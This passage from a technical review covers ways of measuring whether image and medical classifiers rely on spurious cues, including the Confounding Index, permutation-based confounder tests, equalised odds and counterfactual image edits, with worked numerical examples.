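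The index also gives every value of b equal weight. Suppose a procedure has an AUC of 0.85 on both aligned and conflicting images and ignores the cue until b = 0.9. Its AUC then changes linearly, reaching 1 on aligned images and 0 on conflicting ones at b = 1. Its index would be only 0.05. Many real data sets have correlations between 0.9 and 1, so the two curves are worth publishing along with the index.

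### Simulated data and brain scans

In the simulations, each example was a list of 100 random numbers between −10 and 10. The label shifted a few of these numbers by one constant, and the cue shifted a few others by a different constant. The index rose as the cue's shift grew and fell as the label's shift grew. When the cue shifted no numbers, the index was about zero, however easy the task was.

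The real data came from ABIDE, a collection of brain scans from 2,226 people at 40 sites. The classifier had to distinguish people with autism spectrum disorder from controls, using 296 measurements of each brain, such as volumes and thicknesses, instead of the scan itself.

| Cue | Confounding Index, with estimated error |
|---|---|
| Site where the scan was made | 0.54 ± 0.02 |
| Sex of the participant | 0.43 ± 0.03 |
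| Left- or right-handedness | 0.01 ± 0.06 |

Ferrari and colleagues compared three-year age groups. The index was clearly above zero even for neighbouring groups and exceeded 0.6 for groups 11 years apart. IQ differences of up to about 15 points had little effect. They conclude that restricting studies to right-handed people may have been unnecessary, while pooling sites without correction is a real risk.

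The index can be far below 1 even when the data contain enough information to predict a cue almost perfectly. A classifier trained to tell two sites apart had an AUC of 0.99, but the index for site was only 0.54, because it approaches 1 only if the cue dominates the classifier's predictions at very small biases. Curves that start at 0.5 and change linearly to 1 and 0 give an index of 0.5.

All of these tests used logistic regression, a linear classifier. The procedure works for any classifier with two labels, but the figures are weak evidence of how a deep network trained on the scans would behave.

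### Restricted permutation

An older method keeps the correlation between cue and label fixed and tries to remove everything else that connects the image with the label. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) shuffles the labels separately within each value of the cue. If the cue is sex, no label moves between a woman and a man. The researcher trains and tests a new classifier on the shuffled labels, repeats this many times, and takes the average AUC as the measure of confounding. An average of 0.5 is supposed to mean that the classifier learns nothing from the cue.

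They applied the method to phone recordings of people walking, to detect Parkinson's disease. The patients were mostly older than the controls, and age also changes how people walk. Classifiers trained on the real labels had AUCs above 0.81. When labels were shuffled within groups of the same sex and similar age, the AUCs still centred on about 0.7. In a subset where patients and controls were matched in age and sex, the AUCs with shuffled labels centred on about 0.5.

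Ferrari and colleagues found a flaw in this method. Shuffling labels within each value of the cue leaves some information about the true label, because the cue is correlated with it. In a bird data set with equal classes and 95% aligned images, 95% of the birds on water are waterbirds. After shuffling, each bird on water has a 95% chance of the label "waterbird", whatever its true class. The shuffled label agrees with the true one in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of images. A classifier that recognises birds perfectly and ignores the background would therefore have an AUC of 0.905 on the shuffled labels, and the method would indicate severe confounding.

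Their simulations showed the same error. The measure rose steadily with the correlation between cue and label, even though the cue had no effect on the data. It also rose as the task became easier, although an easier task should leave less reason to use the cue.

The group that proposed the method reached a similar conclusion. Chaibub Neto, Tummalacherla and colleagues (2019), in *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders*, analyse a linear model in which every variable has a variance of 1. Let a be the cue's effect on an image feature, e the label's effect on that feature, and c the correlation between cue and label. The expected covariance between the feature and the shuffled label is

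a·c + e·c².

The cue contributes a·c. The other term is the label's own effect, part of which remains after the shuffling because the cue predicts the label. When c = 0.9, 81% of that effect remains. This is consistent with the bird example, where the labels match 90.5% of the time and so have a correlation of 0.81. The measure is unbiased only if the label has no effect on the feature, or in the trivial case where the cue and the label are uncorrelated.

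Chaibub Neto and colleagues still consider the method safe for computer vision because, they argue, such tasks concern associations and not causes. This exception is hard to accept, because the bird calculation uses only the proportions in the data and so holds whatever the direction of causation.

### Predictivity and availability

The Confounding Index measures how strongly a procedure responds to a cue, but some response may be justified, because even the best possible classifier will use a correlated cue if the core feature is ambiguous. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares each network with a Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on the given distribution.

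They distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. To vary the two separately, they generate two hidden numbers for each example, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each follows a bell curve centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A larger μ reduces the overlap between the classes and so raises predictivity. The core feature's predictivity is 90%, which requires a μ of 1.28.

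The network's input is the sum of two vectors in a space of 100 dimensions, one for z_s and one for z_c. The experimenters make each vector by multiplying the variable by an amplification factor and by its own random direction. Raising the shortcut's amplification makes the shortcut more available but adds no information, so it makes no difference to the optimal classifier.

After training, they run the network on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c and calculate

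reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ · sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ · sign(z_c)| ),

where n is 900 and ŷ is the predicted class. The score is meant to run from −1 to 1, which implies that the classes are coded 0 and 1. A network that follows only the shortcut then predicts 1 for the 450 points with positive z_s, so the first sum is n/2, the second is zero and the reliance is 1. Following only the core feature gives −1. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus that of the optimal classifier.

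A network can have a positive shortcut bias and still rely more on the core feature than on the shortcut. In most of the experiments, z_s and z_c also had a correlation of 0.6 within each class. If the shortcut's predictivity is 85%, the optimal classifier weights z_s and z_c in the ratio 0.27 to 0.66, and its reliance is about −0.67. A network with a shortcut bias of 0.5 would have a reliance of about −0.17, so it would still follow the core feature more closely.

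When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, Hermann and colleagues report, networks could favour the shortcut even when it was less predictive. The architecture mattered too:

- With the shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and 85% predictive, the bias grew as layers were added.
- Linear networks had little bias. One hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.
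- Networks also favoured a feature given directly over one that the experimenters had scrambled through several nonlinear layers.

In an image version, each picture contained a circle, whose colour encoded the shortcut, and a square, whose colour encoded the core feature. The researchers varied the shortcut's availability by enlarging the circle. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch became more biased towards the circle as it grew. With a circle covering four times as many pixels as the square, the network favoured the circle even when the circle was less predictive. This could help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually take up more of a photograph than the object does.

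Hermann and colleagues then retrained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the label 99% of the time and the background's reliability varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they conflicted. Both changes were much steeper than for the optimal classifier. The comparison is a little unfair to the network if, as seems likely, the optimal classifier is given the bird type. A network trained from scratch on 1,200 photographs can't identify birds nearly that well, so relying on the background may be sensible given what it has learned.

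Changing the background's availability gives more direct evidence. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background, blurring the background and adding noise to it each made networks rely more on the bird, even though the background still predicted the label equally well.

### A theory of the preference for available features

Hermann and colleagues also derive the effect of availability mathematically. Training a very wide network is approximately the same as kernel regression, which predicts a new example's label from the labels of similar training examples. The kernel, the function that measures similarity, depends on the network's architecture. The researchers rescale one feature slightly and use derivatives of higher and higher order to calculate how much the learned function changes.

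In a linear network, the sensitivities to the two features are equal at every order. In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), they first differ at the ninth derivative. The difference has the same sign as

a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is a feature's amplification and μ its class separation as before. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. A feature with 60% predictivity has a μ of 0.25, so it would outweigh one with 90% once its amplification was about five times as large.

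The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with two fully connected layers, replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation, and treats the variation within each class as very small. The last assumption fits poorly with predictivity, because a feature can be 90% predictive only if the classes overlap. A difference that first appears in the ninth derivative shows the direction of the preference but gives little information about its size.

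Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the small-variance assumption risky and show what changes without it. They consider linear networks trained with squared error on data that form several clusters. If the cluster centres are at right angles and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on a cluster's direction has size

w = π / (v + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and v is the average variance within clusters. Take two aligned clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two conflicting ones with 2.5% each. If v is zero, all four directions get a weight of 1. If v is 0.1, the aligned directions get 0.83 and the conflicting ones 0.20. Noise within the clusters therefore makes a linear network depend mostly on the aligned images.

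This is consistent with the finding that linear networks are unbiased, because the two results measure different things. The weights reported by Lim and colleagues are those of the best linear predictor for the data. A network that has learned this predictor may rely heavily on the shortcut and still have almost no shortcut bias, because the comparison classifier also relies heavily on the shortcut.

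Lim and colleagues also estimated availability for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, by measuring how well a set of labels fits the patterns that the network learns fastest. Labels based on the shortcut fit these patterns better than the true labels did. The researchers chose the shortcut labels from the trained network's predictions, which weakens this evidence.

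### When cue and core feature always coincide

At b = 1, every waterbird in the training set is on water and every landbird is on land. A classifier that uses the bird and one that uses the background therefore fit these images equally well. The training data don't determine the right answer for a waterbird on land, so there is no single optimal classifier to compare a network with. The network's output on such an image depends on the learning procedure.

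*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) is an early study of training sets in which colour, shape and scale identify the label equally well. Networks consistently favoured some cues over others, and the parameter settings that use the favoured cues filled far more of the parameter space than those that use the other cues.

The same approach can rank the cues in a medical data set. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to detect whether a slice of a breast MRI scan contained a tumour. For each experiment, they selected training and validation images so that one attribute matched the label perfectly. In one experiment, all slices with tumours came from white patients and all slices without tumours came from Asian patients. They then tested the networks on patients selected without that correlation.

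| Attribute tied to the label | Validation accuracy, ResNet-50 / ViT | Test accuracy, ResNet-50 / ViT |
|---|---|---|
| None (150 training patients) | 0.71 / 0.75 | 0.77 / 0.79 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.71 |
| Menopause | 0.85 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.69 |
| Scanner's field strength | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.52 / 0.55 |
| Image upside down or not | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.52 / 0.52 |

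ViT is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network than ResNet-50. Every attribute predicted the training labels perfectly, but only field strength and orientation almost completely replaced the tumour as the basis for classification. Won and colleagues repeated those two experiments ten times with different patients and got similar results. They also note that people can't tell the two field strengths apart by eye, so a network can easily pick up a cue that a radiologist can't see.

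*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a network must favor the cue over the core feature. The core feature depends on two inputs jointly. The label is positive if they have opposite signs, so neither input alone predicts it. A third input, the cue, agrees with the label except in a share λ of examples. The network has two layers of weights and is trained on small random batches.

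The network's reliance on the cue grows exponentially at first. Once the network classifies the aligned examples confidently, they contribute little to the loss, and there are too few conflicting examples for it to learn the core feature. If λ shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy tends to 100% on aligned examples and 0% on conflicting ones, even when there is enough data to learn the core feature in the absence of the cue. Preliminary evidence suggests that when λ stays constant, the network eventually learns the core feature too, while retaining the cue. Results from a network trained at b = 0.9 may therefore be a poor guide to what happens at b = 1.

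When every training image shows a bird on its usual background, the labels don't show whether the network should use the bird or the background, so that information has to come from elsewhere. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) supplied it through the network's internal layers. They trained DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs, on a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images, none of which paired a bird with the opposite background. They also showed the network 64 birds, each on both backgrounds, and measured the average change in an internal layer when the background changed from land to water. During training, they added a penalty that discouraged the output from depending on the direction of this change. They recalculated the direction every 100 steps because the network could otherwise come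 to represent the background in another way.

Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with various forms of the penalty. The labelled training images were the same in both cases, so they can't have determined how much the network relied on the background. The 64 birds had no class labels, but the training procedure used them to identify which differences between images to ignore.

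Their medical test is less conclusive. The task was to detect a collapsed lung in 1,152 X-rays, where every patient with the condition had a chest drain and no one else did. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% with training on balanced data, and several versions of the penalty reached at least 56.0%. But each test group had only 25 patients, so an accuracy of 56% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±19 points.

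Fel and colleagues also used conflicting X-rays from outside the training set. To find the direction for the drain, they used 600 further images, balanced so that drains occurred equally often with and without a collapsed lung. In one version, a language model picked out suspicious features without using drain labels, but the balanced images still provided the contrast. They chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which also requires labelled conflicting images.

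### The cost of retraining

Computing a Confounding Index with steps of 0.1, ten repetitions and both directions requires training about 200 models. This takes very little computation for logistic regression but a lot for a large network. Hermann and colleagues trained at least 500 networks for each kind of change to the Waterbirds backgrounds, using small training sets.

Every image needs a label for the cue, and the rarest combination of cue and class limits the size of the training sets. The standard Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land. In the reversed direction, such birds make up half of the training set at b = 1, which limits it to 112 of the 4,795 images. The same limit applies at other values of b, because all the training sets must be the same size. Researchers can make more Waterbirds images by pasting birds onto backgrounds, but medical datasets are limited by the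 number of available patients. To study sex in the brain scans, Ferrari and colleagues had to match people for age, IQ and site, which left about 150 of the 2,226. A procedure that is susceptible to a cue when trained on so few examples may be less susceptible when trained on thousands.

Continuous cues such as age must be divided into groups, and the choice of groups affects how strong the confounding appears. In the Parkinson's data, Chaibub Neto and colleagues found that confounding appeared much weaker with two age groups than with four, and that adding a fifth group made no difference. The Confounding Index compares two groups at a time, so measuring the effect of age fully requires a separate series of training runs for each pair of age groups.

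Retraining also requires access to the training data and the training procedure. A hospital that buys a finished classifier usually has neither, so it can only study the classifier's predictions.

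## Statistical tests on a single test set

Several statistical tests can show whether a classifier's predictions are connected to a cue in a way the label doesn't explain. They need only the label, the prediction and the cue for each test image. A hospital that buys a finished classifier can therefore run it on its own patients' images and test for a connection with, for example, which X-ray machine took each image.

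### Why a plain correlation isn't enough

Suppose a test set has 1,000 patients from a portable machine, of whom 400 have pneumonia, and 1,000 from a fixed machine, of whom 100 have it. Three invented detectors flag the following shares of patients (portable / fixed):

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 80% / 80% | 65% / 35% | 55% / 70% |
| Patients without pneumonia | 10% / 10% | 20% / 15% | 5% / 20% |
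| All patients | 38% / 17% | 38% / 17% | 25% / 25% |

Detectors A and B have the same correlation with the machine. Detector A flags more patients on the portable machine only because more of them are ill, while Detector B flags them more often whether or not they are ill. Detector C has no correlation with the machine because it flags portable images less often than other images with the same label, which cancels out the higher rate of disease among portable patients. Comparing patients with the same label distinguishes A from B and C.

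### The partial confounder test

Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, turned this comparison into a test that also works when the label is a number, such as an intelligence score. The null hypothesis of his partial confounder test is

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y,

which means that the prediction is independent of the cue among people with the same label. The test asks how strongly prediction and cue would correlate if this were true, and whether the real correlation is stronger.

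The first step is to model the cue given the label. For a numerical cue, Spisak fits a smooth curve for the expected cue at each label value and assumes that the actual values are normally distributed around it, with the same spread everywhere. For a categorical cue, such as the hospital, he uses logistic regression. This step doesn't use the predictions, so the test makes no assumption about their distribution.

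The second step is to shuffle the cue among the people in the test set while preserving its relation to the label. Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, devised the method. The computer pairs people off at random and decides for each pair, i and j, whether to swap their cue values. If q(z | y) is the modelled probability (or density) of cue value z at label y, the odds of a swap are

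q(z_j | y_i) · q(z_i | y_j) / [ q(z_i | y_i) · q(z_j | y_j) ].

Consider an example where the cue is age and the label is an intelligence score. Ann is 34 and Ben is 26, and the model's expected age is 30 at Ann's score and 28 at Ben's, with a standard deviation of 4. Swapping their ages would make them fit the scores less well overall, so the odds of a swap are 0.37, a probability of 27%. If Ann and Ben had the same score, the probability would be 50%. After 50 rounds of pairing, the shuffled ages roughly keep their relation to the scores but lose any further connection with the predictions.

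The third step is to compute a test statistic on the real data and on each shuffled copy (1,000 copies by default). Spisak uses the R² between prediction and cue, which is the share of variance in one that the other accounts for. The p-value is the share of shuffled copies whose R² is at least as large as that of the real data.

When the label is a class, as in the pneumonia example, a simpler way to shuffle is to move cue values only between patients with the same label. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test. The real R² between flag and machine is 0.055 for both Detector A and Detector B. After shuffling, A's R² is still about 0.055 on average, so there is no evidence against A. B's R² drops to about 0.02 and almost never exceeds 0.04, so the test rejects the null hypothesis for B.

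Detector C passes, however, because its real R² is zero and every shuffled copy has an R² of at least zero, which makes the p-value 1. Spisak's statistic detects only correlations that are stronger than the label implies, and C's is weaker. The software can still reveal the problem. According to mlconfound's *Documentation*, it also returns the 5%, 50% and 95% points of the shuffled R² values, and a real R² below the 5% point is suspicious.

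### The full confounder test

Spisak's full confounder test reverses the roles of cue and label. Its null hypothesis is

f(X) ⊥ Y | Z,

which holds if the cue alone drives the model. The computer shuffles the labels while preserving their relation to the cue, and compares R² between prediction and label. A low p-value is good news here, because it means that the predictions contain information about the label beyond what the cue provides. (Unlike restricted permutation, the test doesn't retrain the model.)

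That information needn't come from the core feature. Suppose a network trained on the UrbanCars pictures uses only the object beside the car to classify them. In the training data, the object and the background are independent within each class, so on pictures with those proportions the partial test finds no reliance on the background. The full test correctly finds that the background isn't the only influence, so the network passes both tests for the background even though it doesn't use the car.

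### Equalised odds

The null hypothesis of the partial test is the fairness criterion of equalised odds. Romano, Bates and Candès published what they describe as the first formal test of this criterion in *Achieving Equalized Odds by Resampling Sensitive Attributes* (2020), two years before Spisak. For each person, they draw an artificial value of an attribute such as sex or race from the attribute's estimated distribution given the label, instead of shuffling the real values.

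They also use a different statistic. They train a small network on part of the test set to predict the classifier's output from the attribute and the label, then measure its error on the rest, once with the real attributes and many times with artificial ones. If the error is smaller with the real attributes, the classifier's output depends on the attribute in some way that the label doesn't explain. This statistic should detect Detector C's reliance on the machine, because the machine helps predict which patients with a given label C will flag.

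In their simulated example, 90% of people belong to one group, and a different feature matters in each group. An ordinary linear model mostly learns the majority's pattern. Its typical error is 1.79 for the majority and 4.96 for the minority, and the test gives a p-value of 0.001. Adding a penalty for violating equalised odds changes the errors to 3.35 for the majority and 3.07 for the minority and raises the p-value to 0.452, but the overall error also rises from 2.29 to 3.33. The original violation came from fitting the minority badly, which isn't quite what people mean by a shortcut.

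Someone concerned with fairness may object to unequal error rates whatever their cause, but using them to detect shortcuts requires inferring how the model works, which is harder. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) calls a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of label, attribute and prediction. Equalised odds is oblivious, as is anything else computed from the hospital's three columns, so two models that work differently but produce the same distribution will get the same result. The network that flags a patient for either a printed marker or sloping collarbones, but not both, passes for this reason.

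### False positives and power in simulations

Spisak evaluated the partial confounder test on simulated labels, cues and predictions, setting how strongly each influenced the others. When the cue does not influence the prediction, a test at the 5% level should reject the null hypothesis about 5% of the time. This test did so even when the relations were curved or the noise was moderately skewed, and failed only when the noise was extremely skewed.

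Partial correlation is an alternative that removes the label's linear effect from both the prediction and the cue, then correlates what remains. If the label affects both along an S-shaped curve, subtracting a straight line leaves part of the curve in each, and these remainders correlate even though the cue has no influence on the prediction. In Spisak's simulations, a rank-based version produced too many false positives after even slight departures from linearity and normality. The new test was more robust, and when the relations were linear and normal, it detected confounding about as often as ordinary partial correlation.

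The chance of detecting a cue that does influence the predictions depends on the size of the test set:

| People in the test set | Share of the predictions' variance due to the cue | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 4% | 94–100% |
| 500 | about 4% | at least 84% |
| 100 | about 12% | 75–98% |
| 50 | about 12% | at least 50% |

### Brain scans

Spisak then applied the test to models that make predictions from brain connectivity, the correlations in activity between brain regions. The models predicted fluid intelligence in 999 healthy participants from the Human Connectome Project and autism diagnosis in 866 people from ABIDE. These were linear models, not deep networks, but the test uses only a model's outputs.

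He also tried two corrections. Feature regression subtracts from each brain measurement the part the cue predicts. COMBAT is a method for removing differences between batches of data. The table gives R² between prediction and cue, with the p-value of the partial test in brackets.

| Label | Cue | No correction | Feature regression | COMBAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Period when the scan was made | 0.071 (<0.0001) | 0.000 (1.0) | 0.013 (0.65) |
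| Intelligence | Age group | 0.034 (<0.0001) | 0.000 (0.95) | 0.005 (0.16) |
| Autism | Imaging centre | 0.169 (<0.0001) | 0.004 (1.0) | 0.050 (0.009) |
| Autism | Head movement | 0.111 (<0.0001) | 0.002 (0.51) | 0.002 (0.59) |

In the uncorrected autism model, the imaging centre accounted for 17% of the variance in predictions and the diagnosis for 13%, even though centre and diagnosis were barely related (R² = 0.019). COMBAT removed most of the centre's influence, and Spisak leaves open whether the remainder matters in practice.

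The p-values of 1.0 after feature regression mean that practically every shuffled copy had a larger R² than the real data, which also happens with Detector C. This may be a sign of overcorrection, because feature regression removes everything in the scan that the cue predicts, including any part that is there because of the label. Either correction for the imaging centre raised the AUC for autism from 0.71 to 0.75, while correcting for movement lowered it slightly, to 0.69 or 0.70.

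### A p-value is not an effect size

The p-value depends on both the number of patients and the strength of the effect. Suppose a detector finds 80% of pneumonia cases on one machine and 78% on the other. With 250 cases per machine, that difference could easily arise by chance. With 25,000 per machine, it is more than five standard errors from zero, and the test will almost certainly reject the hypothesis of no difference, even though the detector's reliance on the machine is just as slight.

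The two tests may reveal little in a large sample. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* (Raimondo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used 4,677 brain measurements from 28,088 people in the UK Biobank to predict seven self-reported traits, including insomnia, napping and snoring. The models performed poorly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two classes) between 0.50 and 0.59. According to the partial test, age and sex partly drove the best models for every trait except chronotype (whether someone is a morning or an evening person). According to the full test, age and sex didn't fully drive any of the best models.

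Taken alone, the second result suggests that the brain scans contained some information of their own. The researchers then trained the same algorithms on age and sex only. These models did about as well as the brain models for most traits, better for napping and ease of getting up, and worse only for sleep duration. Raimondo and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that brain measurements predict sleep independently of basic characteristics like these. This is compatible with the full test's result, because even a little extra information is enough to make its null hypothesis false. The comparison with the retrained models was more useful because it indicated how much extra information there was.

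A rejection also does not show that the connection is unwanted. The mlconfound package's "generalization test" runs exactly the same computation as the partial test but treats a low p-value as a good result. Researchers use it when a good model should track Z. For instance, *An externally validated resting-state brain connectivity signature of pain-related learning* applies the partial test both to confounders and to other measures of learning that the model was supposed to reflect.

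### No test works for every distribution

*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that a fully general test of conditional independence is impossible when the conditioning variable is continuous. If a test has at most a 5% chance of a false positive under every distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, it also has at most a 5% chance of detecting any violation, which is no better than rejecting at random. Roughly, this is because no two people have exactly the same value of a continuous label. The test has to compare people whose labels are merely close, and the small differences that remain may produce all of the dependence between prediction and cue.

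The theorem doesn't apply when the label has only a few classes, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, as it does for most image classifiers. In that case, a test that shuffles the cue within each class has the correct false positive rate whatever the distribution. Testing a model that predicts an intelligence score requires an assumption. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists the usual options, which include a known formula for the distributions, a good estimate of one variable's distribution given the conditioning variable, and smoothness.

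Spisak's test takes the second option. Berrett and colleagues prove that if the estimated distribution of the cue given the label is wrong, the false positive rate exceeds its nominal level by at most the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is measured over the whole sample, so small errors per person add up in a large test set. The proof assumes that the estimate comes from separate data. Since the estimate needs only cues and labels, a hospital could often get it from the records of many patients whose images the classifier never processed.

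Spisak's test can reject too often when the spread of the prediction and the cue depends on the label. In an example from Shah and Peters, the label is a standard normal score, and the prediction and the cue are each the score multiplied by separate random noise. The two are independent given the score, but both vary more among people with extreme scores. Spisak's model of the cue assumes the same spread at every score, so in a large sample his test would wrongly reject independence about 26% of the time instead of 5%. His simulations don't include this situation, because their noise has the same spread at every value of the label.

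### Errors in the labels

Wrong labels can make a clean detector fail the test, even with two classes and perfect shuffling. Detector A finds 80% of true cases and has a 10% false alarm rate on both machines. Suppose the labelling software mislabels 10% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, also on both machines.

| | Portable machine | Fixed machine |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as pneumonia | 420 | 180 |
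| Of these, truly ill | 86% | 50% |
| Of these, flagged by Detector A | 70% | 45% |

The difference between 70% and 45% is far too large to be chance, so the partial test will reject its null hypothesis, even though neither the detector nor the software treats the machines differently. Pneumonia is rarer among patients imaged on the fixed machine, so a larger share of their pneumonia labels are mistakes, and the detector correctly does not flag most of the mislabelled patients.

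Psychologists face the same problem when they control for a trait that a questionnaire measures imperfectly. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found false positive rates that approached 100% in some large samples. Larger samples raise the rate because they make the spurious difference easier to detect. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* reports that the risk is also greater when the other two variables are measured well. This raises the risk for classifiers, because the prediction and the machine are usually known exactly.

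Labelling errors can also differ between groups, as they may have between the hospitals in Zech and colleagues' study. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that a classifier that satisfies equalised odds on the recorded labels then can't also satisfy it on the true labels, unless its predictions are random. It is sensible to calculate how many wrong labels would explain the observed difference, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) does for predictions of reoffending. If a plausible error rate could explain the difference, the rejection provides little evidence about the model.

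### When the plain correlation is the right test

The pneumonia task is anti-causal. In a causal task, where the image affects the label, comparing cases with the same label can be a mistake.

Suppose dermatologists at two clinics, each with its own camera, label photographs of skin lesions as suspicious or benign. Half of the lesions at each clinic have an irregular outline, which looks the same through either camera. The dermatologists at the first clinic are cautious and call 90% of irregular lesions and 50% of regular ones suspicious, while those at the second call 50% and 10% suspicious. The clinic is a common cause of the camera and the label. A model that flags all irregular lesions and no others is invariant to the camera.

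| Share of lesions that the model flags | First clinic | Second clinic |
|---|---|---|
| All lesions | 50% | 50% |
| Lesions labelled suspicious | 64% | 83% |
| Lesions labelled benign | 17% | 36% |

Given enough lesions, the partial confounder test would reject its null hypothesis. Dermatologists at the first clinic are cautious and label many regular lesions "suspicious", so a smaller share of the suspicious lesions there are irregular. Conditioning on the label therefore creates a dependence between outline and camera that is otherwise absent. The plain correlation, which was useless for the three pneumonia detectors, gives the right result here. The theorem of Veitch and colleagues predicts this for a causal task with a common cause and no selection.

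Neither test would work if the first clinic also saw more irregular lesions. The model would then flag more lesions there for a legitimate reason, and controlling for the labels wouldn't remove the difference. Recording the clinic wouldn't help either, because each clinic has only one camera. Photographing the same lesions with both cameras would separate the effect of the camera from differences between the lesions.

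## Changing the cue inside the image

A researcher can alter a cue in a stored image and run the classifier on both versions, which is useful since clinics seldom photograph the same lesion with two cameras. If only the cue differs, it must have caused any difference between the predictions. This tests counterfactual invariance directly, one image at a time, instead of looking for the statistical patterns that invariance implies.

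### Three measures from the same pairs

Let X(1) be an image with the cue and X(0) the same image without it. Let s be the classifier's score for one class, and f the class it predicts. Then

flip rate = P( f(X(1)) ≠ f(X(0)) )

mean change in score = E| s(X(1)) − s(X(0)) |

average causal effect = E[ s(X(1)) ] − E[ s(X(0)) ].

*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the third measure for image classifiers. This measure differs from comparing images that happen to have the cue with images that don't. Detector A in the last section flagged more patients on the portable machine, but the machine's average causal effect is zero if the detector doesn't use the machine as a cue.

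Suppose a researcher pastes the portable machine's printed marker onto 100 X-rays from the fixed machine, with these results:

| Number of X-rays | Score without marker | Score with marker | Flips at a threshold of 0.5 | Flips at a threshold of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.10 | 0.35 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.65 | Yes | No |
| 27 | 0.60 | 0.85 | No | No |

Every score rises by 0.25, so the mean change and the average causal effect are both 0.25. The flip rate is only 3% at a threshold of 0.5, because few patients have scores close to it, but 70% at a threshold of 0.3. A low flip rate may therefore not hold at other thresholds or for other sets of patients.

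The average causal effect can also be misleading, because positive and negative changes cancel out. The network that flags patients with either the marker or sloping collarbones, but not both, has a flip rate of 100% but an average effect of zero, because adding the marker makes it flag half of the patients and stop flagging the other half.

The measured effect of changing a cue also depends on whether the researcher records log-odds or probabilities. Many networks compute log-odds first and then convert them to a probability. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.88, but raises 0.99 only to 0.9986. If the researcher records only probabilities, a network whose probability is already near 1 can look unaffected by a cue.

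Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network that classified pictures of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In one training set, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Recolouring the bars didn't change the predictions, so the network did not rely on colour despite the correlation. A method that detects concepts inside the network nevertheless gave colour the maximum importance score of 1.0.

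### Pasting a patch

The simplest edit adds or removes a small artefact. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, used it to compare architectures on four standard data sets. They put a 4-by-4-pixel white square in every training image, at a different place for each class, and tested the networks on images with and without the square. They measured the absolute difference between the two accuracies. On paired images, this is a lower bound on the flip rate, since accuracy can't change by 40 points unless at least 40% of the predictions change.

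All the networks classified images almost perfectly with the square and much worse without it. Accuracy fell least for convolutional networks, more for multilayer perceptrons, which connect every pixel to every unit in the first layer, and most for vision transformers. High learning rates made the drop larger. An earlier version of the paper, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025), ranked the architectures the same way and found that longer training also made the drop larger.

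The transformer result depends on positional encodings, which are numbers that represent where each part of the image is. According to the results and conclusion of the 2026 paper, transformers with these encodings relied most on the square, while those without them did nearly as well as convolutional networks. The abstract states the opposite. The version in the results is more plausible, because a transformer without positional encodings has little information about where the square is, and only the square's position identifies the class.

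This makes the experiment weak evidence that transformers are more prone to shortcuts in general. The cue was the square's position, which one architecture may be able to use more easily than another. The square also identified the class perfectly in training, so nothing in the data favoured using the object over the square. An architecture that is worse at recognising the objects will lose more accuracy when the square is removed, so the comparison also needs each architecture's accuracy after training without squares.

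### Swapping backgrounds

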